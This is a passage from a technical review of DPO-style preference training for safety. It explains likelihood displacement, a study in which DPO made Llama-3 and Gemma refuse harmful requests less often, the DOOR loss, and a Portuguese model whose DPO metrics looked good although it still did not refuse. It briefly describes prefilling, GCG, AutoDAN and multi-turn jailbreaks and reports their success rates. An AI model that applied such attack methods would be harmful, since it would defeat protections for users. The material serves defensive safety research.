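| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood and nearly eliminated the collateral damage. Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, so singling out unlikely responses may matter less than limiting the total push. All three losses that protected the chosen response also cut the fall in the rejected response's likelihood by more than half.

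This may be only a small drawback for safety training. A fall of 7.3 nats still makes the rejected text about 1,500 times less likely. Under Gate-DPO, the likelihood of the rejected response also falls much more than that of unrelated text, whereas under DPO it fell slightly less, so Gate-DPO's effect is more specific to the rejected response. Two AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts and did not cover harmful requests.

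*ACPO* (2026) also weakens the rejected term, in models that handle both images and text. It reports each response's implicit reward, which in DPO is β times its change in log-probability. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early in training, then lost most of that gain and ended at about +2, so the chosen response was still more likely than at the start. The rejected reward fell to −25. With the changed loss, the chosen and rejected rewards ended near +10 and −20.

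Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty from which DPO derives with one that covers only the responses in the dataset, and they prove that DPO's loss also follows from this narrower penalty. With t = π/π_ref, the KL divergence is the sum of π_ref · t ln t over all responses. The sum is smallest when every t equals 1, but each term on its own is smallest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. Under the narrower penalty, the optimum therefore leaves each response in the dataset, including the chosen one, with at most 37% of its original probability, provided some unseen response earns at least as high a reward.

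The SquareDPO loss uses (ln t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. In practice, this replaces the fixed β with β · π_ref/π, calculated separately for each response. If a response's log-likelihood has fallen 3 nats below its value under the reference model, its effective β is about 20 times larger.

With the paper's β of 0.01, DPO needs a gap of 200 nats to reach a margin of 2. SquareDPO reaches that margin if the rejected response loses 3.9 nats and the chosen one doesn't change. If the chosen response loses 3.9 nats, the margin falls by 2, so the loss function strongly discourages large falls in that response's likelihood. It gives almost no incentive to raise the likelihood, because doing so can add at most 0.004 to the margin.

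The measured curves fit this. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquareDPO, but by less, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The table below follows the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch and gives the share that kept falling without interruption:

| Model and loss | Through epoch 2 | Through epoch 3 | Through epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 99.99% | 99.74% | 99.63% |
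| Llama-3-8B, SquareDPO | 10.91% | 9.38% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, DPO | 93.72% | 39.99% | 35.57% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, SquareDPO | 25.56% | 6.24% | 1.64% |

SquareDPO's win rate against the original Llama-3 model also stayed at about 51% through all four epochs, while DPO's dropped to 34.7%. Pipano and colleagues report likelihood changes only for the chosen responses, but the arithmetic above suggests that the likelihood of the rejected responses fell much less than under DPO.

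The simplest change is to add an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response. DPO's upward push on that log-probability fades as the margin grows, but the SFT term continues to raise it. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on tasks involving company filings. Averaged over eight runs, the chosen reward barely moved, ending at +0.05, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2.

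These rewards are not comparable with the falls in the earlier runs, because Yuan's length-normalized loss divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. The rewards are therefore in nats per token, and a fall of 14.2 nats per token is 1,420 nats for a 100-token response. With β = 0.5, as in this run, ordinary DPO would reach the same margin of about 7 with a gap of 14 nats for the whole response.

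The figure also depends on how Yuan measured it. The model trained with its base weights compressed to 4 bits. When Yuan attached the same trained adapters to the uncompressed model, the rejected reward was only about −5.9. The chosen reward stayed close to zero in both cases.

Other good answers became less likely even though the likelihood of the chosen responses held steady. In one test, the model sorted queries into five categories, a task that the preference pairs did not cover. Accuracy fell from 94% to 64%, and the log-likelihood of the correct labels fell by 1.47 nats per token on the uncompressed model. Yuan's results include no comparison run without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the damage came from lowering the likelihood of the rejected responses, from the SFT term or from both.

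## Llama-3 and Gemma trained to refuse, and refusing less

When a chosen response loses probability, the effect on users depends on which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, as when "yes" replaces "Yes", and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their main experiment, they used DPO to train two models to refuse dangerous requests more often, but both ended up refusing them far less often.

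### The experiment

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most unsafe requests at the start. The experiment copies a common situation, in which a developer wants to make a fairly safe model safer:

1. The researchers took the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and dropped 15 that lacked human-labelled example answers. They trained on 85% of the rest (about 370 prompts) and held out the others.
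2. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so the data was on-policy.
3. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals beat non-refusals. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen one.
4. Each model then trained with DPO for one pass over its own pairs, at β = 0.1. With batches of 32, that is only about a dozen updates.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Non-refusals before | Non-refusals after |
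|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | 19.5% | 45.2% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness on ordinary requests. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before DPO, Llama's two sampled answers were both short refusals, but after DPO it wrote the email.

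The preference pairs are the main clue to why the models refused less after training. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In most pairs, DPO therefore lowered the likelihood of a perfectly good refusal because a reward model had slightly preferred another one.

The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 48.1 nats in Llama and 59.2 in Gemma. The DPO loss improved, so the log-likelihood of the rejected responses must have fallen even more on average. Since most of the chosen and rejected responses were refusals, training made the exact wording of the models' own refusals far less likely. The total probability of a non-refusal changed much less, but it rose when it should have fallen. In Llama, it rose by a factor of 2.6, or about 1 nat.

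The size of the effect probably depends on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and used the largest at which the loss still improved, so a lower one might have had a smaller effect. The effect isn't specific to DPO's loss, because refusals also dropped under IPO, and the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 65.9 nats in Llama and 73.4 in Gemma. IPO had largely prevented such a fall in the earlier Pythia runs, but these runs used a β of 0.01, at which IPO's target gap is 50 nats.

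### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

The researchers reproduced the problem with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one.

In OLMo-1B, a small research model, the steepest fall in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This rise was temporary, and by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a leading space, which mean the same as the chosen answer. The refusal experiment used a different learning rate and stopped after about a dozen updates, so it's unclear whether longer training would have brought the refusals back.

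Other models and word pairs gave similar results. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. The effect also appeared without prior SFT. In seven of ten runs that trained Gemma-2B this way to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the three words whose probability had risen most after five steps.

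The explanation lies in the last step of the model's computation. The model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. A token's score, which goes into the softmax, is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state. To widen the gap between two tokens, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction

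(output vector of the chosen token) − (output vector of the rejected token)

This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, according to how well its own vector lines up with that direction.

Suppose hidden states and output vectors are single numbers, with No = −1, Never = −1.5 and Yes = +1. "No" and "Never" have the same sign because they mean similar things. Training moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never, which is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, so the hidden state increases. For each increase of 1, the score of "No" falls by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 1.5 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

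| Hidden state | P(No) | P(Never) | P(Yes) | Log-odds of No over Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 | +0.5 |
| +2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | +1.0 |

DPO is designed to increase the value in the last column, which rises at every step, but the model now outputs "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancelled most of their shared negative meaning, and the little that remained pointed towards "Yes".

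The same thing can happen with real output vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. In Gemma-2B, Razin and colleagues split the direction from "Never" to "No" into a part along the vector for "No", of length 0.16, and a part at right angles to it, of length 3.14. Almost all the movement was therefore unrelated to making "No" more likely.

The toy example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training also changes them, which helps the chosen token. The researchers prove that when only the output vectors can change, training on a single one-token pair never lowers the chosen token's probability. The squeezing effect was derived in a similar setting, so they argue that it can't fully explain displacement and that the movement of the hidden states matters.

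The same explanation probably accounts for part of the result of the refusal experiment, with two refusals in place of "No" and "Never" and compliance in place of "Yes". But one of the paper's own checks doesn't fit it. The researchers also trained on only the pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. By analogy, probability should have moved from compliance to refusals. Instead, refusals dropped about as much as they had on the full dataset. The theory gives a formula for which long responses gain probability, but the formula depends on coefficients whose signs are hard to predict, and Razin and colleagues leave the general question open.

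### The CHES score

For longer responses, the theory yields a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the model's hidden states at every position of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

The first term measures how closely the two responses' hidden states line up. When they line up well, making the rejected response less likely usually makes the chosen one less likely too. The second term measures the overlap of the chosen response with itself, which represents how much raising the likelihood of each of its tokens raises the likelihood of the others. A high score means that the first effect outweighs the second, so the chosen response should become less likely.

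The CHES score has the same form as a·b − |a|² in Jian and colleagues' formula for a small DPO step, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives a similar condition on gradients and calls the effect gradient entanglement. CHES is more practical because it takes only one forward pass over the data, but it simplifies the exact expression. There, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES sets them all to 1. On average, just over 69% of the measured coefficients were positive.

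The simplification seems good enough to rank pairs. Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected five groups of 512 ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group separately. In every model tested, the higher the group's scores, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden states, barely predicted these changes.

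CHES also depends on response length. Suppose every hidden state were the same unit vector. With 10 chosen tokens and 20 rejected ones, the score would be 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, it would be 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Filtering by this score would favour pairs with long chosen responses. For the safety data, the researchers therefore averaged the hidden states instead of summing them, which gives 0 in both cases.

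### Changing the data or adding an SFT term

They then tried three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. The second added an SFT term to the loss. The third replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each pairing an answer that people had labelled a refusal with one they had labelled a non-refusal. A variety of other models had written these answers.

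The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-likelihood, in nats:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term, all pairs | +28.6 | +20.2 | did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-CHES 5% | −27.7 | −45.7 | rose, by more than with the SFT term |

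The last row is the most surprising, because Llama's chosen responses became about a trillion times less likely and yet the model refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make this a case of benign displacement. The SFT term raised the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by 20 to 29 nats, as designed, but it improved refusals less, so a developer who compared the two remedies by that log-likelihood would have picked the less effective one.

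Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Above 15%, refusals dropped again. Most of the pairs that CHES marked as harmful to training contained either two refusals or none.

The gold pairs are the closest in this study to the textbook safety pair, a clear refusal against a clear harmful answer, and DPO on them caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. The drop from 74.4% to 33.4% is evidence about pairs of similar answers, and shouldn't be cited as evidence that DPO on clear pairs makes models less safe. A developer can easily end up with similar answers by sampling from a model that already refuses most of the time.

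The gold result also offers only limited reassurance. The learning rate was a fifth of that in the main run, because the researchers tuned it separately. The gold refusals came from other models, so they probably started out less likely and had more room to rise. The evidence comes from one small dataset and two fairly small models, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that the failure or the fix is universal.

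Other researchers object to filtering because it discards so much data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that similar pairs still carry useful information and that the loss function is the problem. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update direction. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also keeps the difficult pairs. When used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, its method beat two losses designed to prevent displacement, one of which was DPO with an added SFT term. Neither paper directly addresses refusals, since UltraFeedback is general preference data and ComPO's main gains are in general win rates.

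Training on distinct pairs can also fail if the responses differ in the wrong way. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on 10,000 safety prompts, using response pairs from several sources. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, but the models remained easy to jailbreak. A linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which suggests that the models had learned to copy GPT-4o's style instead of what to refuse.

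The safest models in that study trained on their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several. This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' result, since their failure also came from pairs of the model's own answers. The results may differ because picking the best and worst of several answers gives a bigger difference in safety than comparing just two, especially in a model that doesn't yet refuse almost everything, but neither study tests this. Together, the studies suggest that the two responses in a pair should differ in whether they help with the harmful request and in little else.

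### Separate terms for refusals and harmful answers

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss called DOOR, which has one term that makes refusals more likely and another that makes harmful answers less likely, instead of relying on the gap between the two responses.

They criticize DPO's gradient on two grounds. First, σ(−margin) scales the gradient on both responses, so a large fall in the harmful answer's likelihood also weakens the upward push on the refusal, even if the refusal has become no more likely. Second, DPO doesn't directly penalize responses outside the dataset.

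For a refusal s and a harmful answer h to prompt x, the DOOR loss is

L = −log π(s | x, opening of h) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · [log π(h|x) − log π_ref(h|x)] )

The first term is ordinary refusal fine-tuning, except that the first few tokens of the harmful answer come before the refusal. This trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. The second term is negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the harmful answer below its probability under the reference model.

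If β is 0.5, as in the experiments, and the harmful answer has lost 10 nats while the refusal hasn't changed, the DPO margin is 5. σ(−margin) has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so the refusal gets about 1% of its original push. Under DOOR, the push on the harmful answer fades by the same proportion, but the refusal term keeps its full weight. Because that term is an ordinary log-likelihood, raising the refusal's probability also lowers the probability of every alternative, including responses that never appeared in the data. DPO lacks this effect at the first token because the normalizing parts of its two pushes cancel there.

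A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. Each refusal token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, with that ratio raised to the power 1/τ. The main results use τ = 5, so a token such as "cannot" that DPO had made 32 times more likely would have a weight of 2.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 pairs, each with a clear refusal and a clear harmful answer. The original model wrote the refusals, a jailbroken copy wrote the harmful answers, and people checked both. Training on 400 ordinary instructions as well helped preserve the models' general abilities.

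The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its first four columns show how often each attack succeeded. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that avoids a refusal, and multi-turn attacks lead up to the harmful request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Safe prompts refused |
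|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DOOR did better than DPO on every measure here. But most of the gain against prefilling came from refusal fine-tuning with harmful openings, which alone cut the share of successful attacks from 54.7% to 7.1%. Adding the unlearning term lowered that share only to 5.5%, though it helped more against GCG and AutoDAN. Training on harmful openings also made a large difference when the researchers tested it separately, and it helped DPO less than it helped refusal fine-tuning.

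None of the methods reduced successful multi-turn attacks on Llama by much. W-DOOR prevented about seven more than the original model did, out of 94 conversations. On Gemma, W-DOOR cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%, while DPO cut it to 44.6% and DOOR only to 52.5%. W-DOOR also made both models refuse more safe prompts than the originals did.

As the DPO row shows, DPO with clear pairs reduced successful prefilling attacks by more than half. But when Zhao and colleagues scored the training refusals after a harmful opening, the refusals' tokens had a lower average log-probability under the DPO model than under the original. Clear pairs may be enough to prevent the collapse in refusals seen in Llama and Gemma on SORRY-Bench, but they don't guarantee that refusals become more likely in every context where the model should refuse.

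## A model with near-perfect DPO metrics that still did not refuse

Manacá-1B is a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese, with 1.72 billion parameters, from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Its developers ran DPO on the standard kind of pair, a refusal set against a harmful answer, whereas the Llama and Gemma runs on SORRY-Bench had gone wrong mainly with pairs of similar answers. By the end, DPO's own accuracy measure was close to 100%, but the model refused none of the 16 new harmful requests the developers tried.

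### Three attempts with DPO

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts, two on the model's first generation and one on its second:

1. The first used pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset, with no answers from Manacá itself. The model over-optimized and became no safer.
2. The second used Manacá's own answers. Each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had actually given.
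3. The third trained the second-generation model on public datasets, one of which had about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. This didn't make the model safer either.

The second attempt had two rounds, both with β = 0.1. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher reward (β times its change in log-probability) than the rejected one.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
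|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Chosen reward | about 0.00 | +0.85 |
| Margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | about 1.0 |
| New harmful requests refused | no effect | 0 of 16 |

After round 2, the model also failed to refuse four of its own training prompts, so poor generalization to new requests can't fully explain the failures.

For that check, the developers kept the adapter (the small set of extra weights that DPO had trained) separate from the main model, because merging the two can round small changes away. Rounding during merging therefore did not cause Manacá's failure. jackf857's model card for another small DPO run, *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-DPO-HH*, describes a similar danger during training. Near a weight of 0.01, neighbouring values in the common bfloat16 format are 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ apart, while a single update at such learning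 rates is only about 10⁻⁶, so rounding can erase the update.

Refusal fine-tuning did work. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, the first generation's model card, menezesbruno reports that the fine-tuning raised refusals of new harmful requests from 0% to 75%. For the second generation, Menezes and colleagues trained on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers and general data. The refusal rate rose from 1–3% to 97.2% of 218 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.1% to 98.7%. The developers read the six answers that weren't counted as refusals and found that four were refusals in unexpected words and one was a real failure. They don't explain the sixth. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. An earlier version, with much less general data in its training mix, had refused half of a smaller set of harmless requests.

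This isn't a controlled comparison of DPO with refusal fine-tuning, because the 97.2% comes from the second-generation model and the 0 of 16 from the first. Sixteen requests is also a very small sample. A model that refused 17% of the time would have a 5% chance of refusing none of them. But the first generation's rise to 75% is much too large for the small sample to explain.

### What the rewards mean in nats

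Menezes and colleagues don't convert their rewards into probabilities, but the arithmetic is short. A chosen reward of 0.85 and a margin of 1.03 imply a rejected reward of −0.18, and dividing by β gives nats:

| | Reward | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.85 | +8.5 nats | about 4,900 times more likely |
| Harmful answer | −0.18 | −1.8 nats | about 6 times less likely |
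| Refusal relative to harmful answer | 1.03 | +10.3 nats | about 30,000 times more likely |

These are inferences from averages over the training pairs. Individual pairs could be very different from the average, and in some of them the harmful answer may have become more likely.

More than four-fifths of the margin came from the refusal becoming more likely, the reverse of the usual pattern in DPO. The harmful answer lost only 1.8 nats, whereas the rejected responses in the Pythia-410M run lost 26. In jackf857's run, which used the same β and half an epoch of Anthropic's data, the rejected reward also ended at −0.18, equivalent to the same 1.8 nats. But the margin in that run was only 0.20, a fifth as large, because the likelihood of the chosen response had hardly changed.

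"Near-perfect" also describes only the accuracy, which reaches 1.0 as soon as every pair has a positive margin, however small. Menezes and colleagues call a margin of 1.0 perfect, but it is about a third of 2.94, the optimal margin when annotators prefer the refusal 95% of the time. At a margin of 1.03, the loss is about 0.31, and the gradient weight on a typical pair is still about half its initial value.

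The learning rate was also low. Hugging Face notes that developers typically train adapters at about 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate in round 2, so undertraining is a plausible explanation for at least this attempt. Menezes and colleagues conclude that DPO can "train perfectly and change behavior by zero". The run doesn't support a claim that strong, but their advice to check real generations is sound.

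### Why the model kept complying

None of these figures gives the probability that the model refuses, so an explanation has to assume a starting value. Suppose, generously, that the refusal's entire gain of 8.5 nats went into the total probability of refusing:

| Chance of refusing before DPO (assumed) | Chance after | Expected refusals in 16 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 0.0008 |
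| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 7.9 |

If the model initially refused one in a million requests, there would be about a 92% chance that it refused none of 16, even after a 4,900-fold improvement. If it initially refused 1 in 10,000, random sampling would almost certainly produce some refusals after the same improvement. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, might still produce none, because complying would still be more likely than refusing.

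The gain may also have gone mostly to tokens after the first. If a refusal has 50 tokens and each gains the same amount, the first becomes only 1.19 times more likely. The model would then be better at finishing a refusal that someone else had started, but it would almost never start one. Menezes and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the margin compares two fixed texts while behaviour depends on the first token the model generates.

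The fall in the harmful answers gives a further clue. Suppose the rejected responses are random samples of the harmful answers the model gave before DPO. Then, for each prompt,

average change in their log-probability = ln(H_after / H_before) − KL

H is the total harmful probability, and the KL divergence measures how much the mix of harmful answers has changed. The divergence is never negative, so H can't have fallen by more nats than the average sample did. For Manacá, this means that compliance on a typical training prompt fell by at most a factor of six. A model that had almost always complied would still comply at least 17% of the time.

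Compliance would drop as low as 17% only if all 1.8 nats came from reweighting. The model would then have done something else about five times in six. If it was refusing in those cases, it should have refused once or twice on the four training prompts. It seems more likely that part of the 1.8 nats came from changes in wording. This is tentative, because four prompts are few and the 17% limit doesn't hold if the developers picked out particular harmful answers or generated them greedily.

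Refusal fine-tuning is less prone to this failure. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds 9.2 nats to the SFT loss, and training can remove them only by making the token likely. In DPO, a 9.2-nat gain in the refusal's log-probability counts the same whichever tokens it comes from.

The models that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's answers also had good training metrics but were not safe. After that training, 56% of jailbreak attempts on Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded. When Llama wrote both responses in each training pair itself, the training loss stayed higher, but only 16% of attempts succeeded.

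That failure is different from Manacá's. Wang and colleagues attribute it to superficial cues. On similar pairs with human-chosen responses, they tried matching the average length of the two responses, cleaning up the formatting and matching how relevant the answers were. None of this helped much, so it is unclear exactly what the models had learned.

### Scoring fixed texts or letting the model write

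The harmful answers in Manacá's training texts became six times less likely, but a user would see no difference. Much of the disagreement between such figures comes from how researchers choose to measure the change.

Teacher forcing is exact and repeatable. It can detect a change in the likelihood of an answer that the model gives once in a billion tries, which no practical amount of sampling would find. But it scores each token with all the preceding tokens already in place, and the model may never write those tokens itself. The same problem occurs outside safety. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, has a chapter on how teacher forcing gave misleading results in a visual reasoning task.

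The first token is an exception because only the prompt precedes it, so its teacher-forced probability equals the probability that the model will generate it when sampling at a temperature of 1. Menezes and colleagues could have foreseen the problem from probabilities that DPO already computes, by checking how likely the refusals' first tokens were before and after training.

Free generation measures what users get, but the results are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same ordinary instructions, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Testing a single model repeatedly also gave different scores. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average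 but had no clear effect on Mistral-7B.

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but can miss rare harmful answers. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per query, they found harmful answers to between 6 and 60 times as many queries as with greedy decoding.

Scores on fixed text and judgments of generated answers can also diverge as training goes on. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared how often a model gives the chosen response the higher probability with how often judges prefer its generated answers. Both rose early in training, while the model was still close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the model had changed too much. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that lowering the DPO loss isn't the same as raising the win rate, even under idealized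 conditions. Fixed-text scores are therefore probably most useful when training has changed the model only slightly, and need more checking against generated answers after heavy training.

### Whole responses, single tokens and length

The log-probability of a whole response is the natural choice for theory because it measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. But a drop in log-probability for one response is hard to compare with a drop for a much longer one.

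Per-token averages such as perplexity correct for this, but they dilute a change in the opening of the response. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so these probabilities don't describe the model's behaviour.

Whether responses are scored per token or as a whole can change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested four public models that had already been through preference training. The models ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in 53% to 54% of pairs when responses were scored per token, but in only 40% to 42% when they were scored as a whole. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total probability.

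For safety, the likelihood of the first token or first few tokens is the closest measure of whether a model will refuse or comply. A drop in that likelihood applies to every harmful answer that starts the same way, including answers nobody has collected. But a model can start a refusal in dozens of ways, and some of those words could also begin a harmful answer, so a researcher who tracks only "Sorry" may mistake a change in phrasing for a change in whether the model refuses. Scoring only the first token also misses cases where a model starts to comply and then stops.

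### Who wrote the harmful texts

When harmful answers are sampled from the model before training, the identity above makes their average fall in log-probability an upper limit on the fall in the log of the total harmful probability. Other texts don't provide this limit. When harmful answers are sampled from the *trained* model, their average fall is a lower limit, so the total must have fallen by at least that many nats.

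In the synonym example from the start, the rejected text lost 21 nats while the total didn't change. New harmful samples from the original model would lose only about 1.0 nat on average, and samples from the trained model would have gained about 1.0. From these two averages, we could conclude that the total changed by at most 1 nat in either direction, which is much closer to the truth than the 21-nat drop.

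These limits require random, unselected samples, ideally ones the model didn't train on. The lower limit also becomes impractical when training succeeds, because the trained model hardly writes any harmful answers to score. Since each model has its own samples, the results are hard to compare across models.

Scoring every model on the same texts from another model solves the comparison problem. Such texts are also easy to get when the model being tested already refuses nearly everything. But, like other off-policy responses, they may have had almost no probability before training, and any drop in their probability may reflect the other model's style more than their harmfulness.

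Human-written answers don't depend on any model's habits and can include material that models rarely produce, such as details only an expert would know. They have the same weakness as other models' texts, possibly to a greater degree, because people's phrasing is often harder for a language model to predict. Harmless texts from the same source can again serve as a baseline. If the likelihood of harmful and harmless texts falls equally, the model has moved away from the source.

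### The baseline and the units

With the default reference model, DPO's rewards measure the effect of DPO but not of any earlier refusal fine-tuning. If a harmful answer lost 12 nats of log-probability in refusal fine-tuning and 3 more in DPO, the drop is 3 nats relative to the model before DPO and 15 relative to the model before refusal fine-tuning. A company describing its finished model might reasonably report the larger figure, while someone comparing DPO with SFT needs the drop from each step.

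The two measurements also have to use the same prompt format, because a change of format could easily outweigh the effect of training. Menezes and colleagues found that an earlier checkpoint of Manacá assigned an average probability of 0.656 to each token it wrote in the format it was trained on, but 0.347 in three chat formats it had not been trained on.

The same fall can then sound large or small depending on the units. The table below takes Manacá's average of 1.8 nats and applies it to a hypothetical harmful answer of 200 tokens with a starting perplexity of 3:

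| Way of stating the fall | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ratio of probabilities | 6 times less likely |
| Percentage | 83% less likely |
| Log-probability of the response | −1.8 nats |
| DPO reward at β = 0.1 | −0.18 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.009 nats |
| Perplexity | from 3.00 to 3.03 |
| Absolute probability | from 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |

Differences in nats are usually the most convenient measure because they add up across training stages and cancel out a text's initial probability, but they can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a harmful answer starts out 40 nats more likely than the refusal. After a shift of 10.3 nats toward the refusal, the harmful answer is still 29.7 nats more likely, yet the pair counts as a success in DPO's accuracy metric. With β = 0.1, reversing the order would take a margin above 4. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses an order that the reference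 model has wrong.

Absolute likelihoods would show this, but they still wouldn't be enough to predict what the model will do. A model that nearly always complies can assign a short refusal a far higher likelihood than any one long harmful answer, because its probability of complying is spread over so many possible answers.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks such as airline bookings and retail. A high margin could accompany a fall in correct responses, and a positive chosen reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the accuracy. But a positive chosen reward doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change, because Manacá's was well above zero and it still did not refuse.

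### Averages over prompts

The mean drop in log-likelihood uses all the data and is fairly stable with a few hundred prompts, but it can hide the prompts that matter most. If the log-likelihood of the harmful response falls by 11 nats on 90 of 100 prompts and doesn't change on the other ten, the mean drop is 9.9 nats, but the model is as dangerous as before on those ten.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, make the same point about safe answers that become less likely during later fine-tuning. They prove that limiting the average loss still allows losses above τ on a fraction α of prompts, provided α × τ is below the limit. An average loss of 1 nat could therefore include losses of 19 nats on 5% of prompts. They propose limiting the share of prompts whose loss exceeds a threshold.

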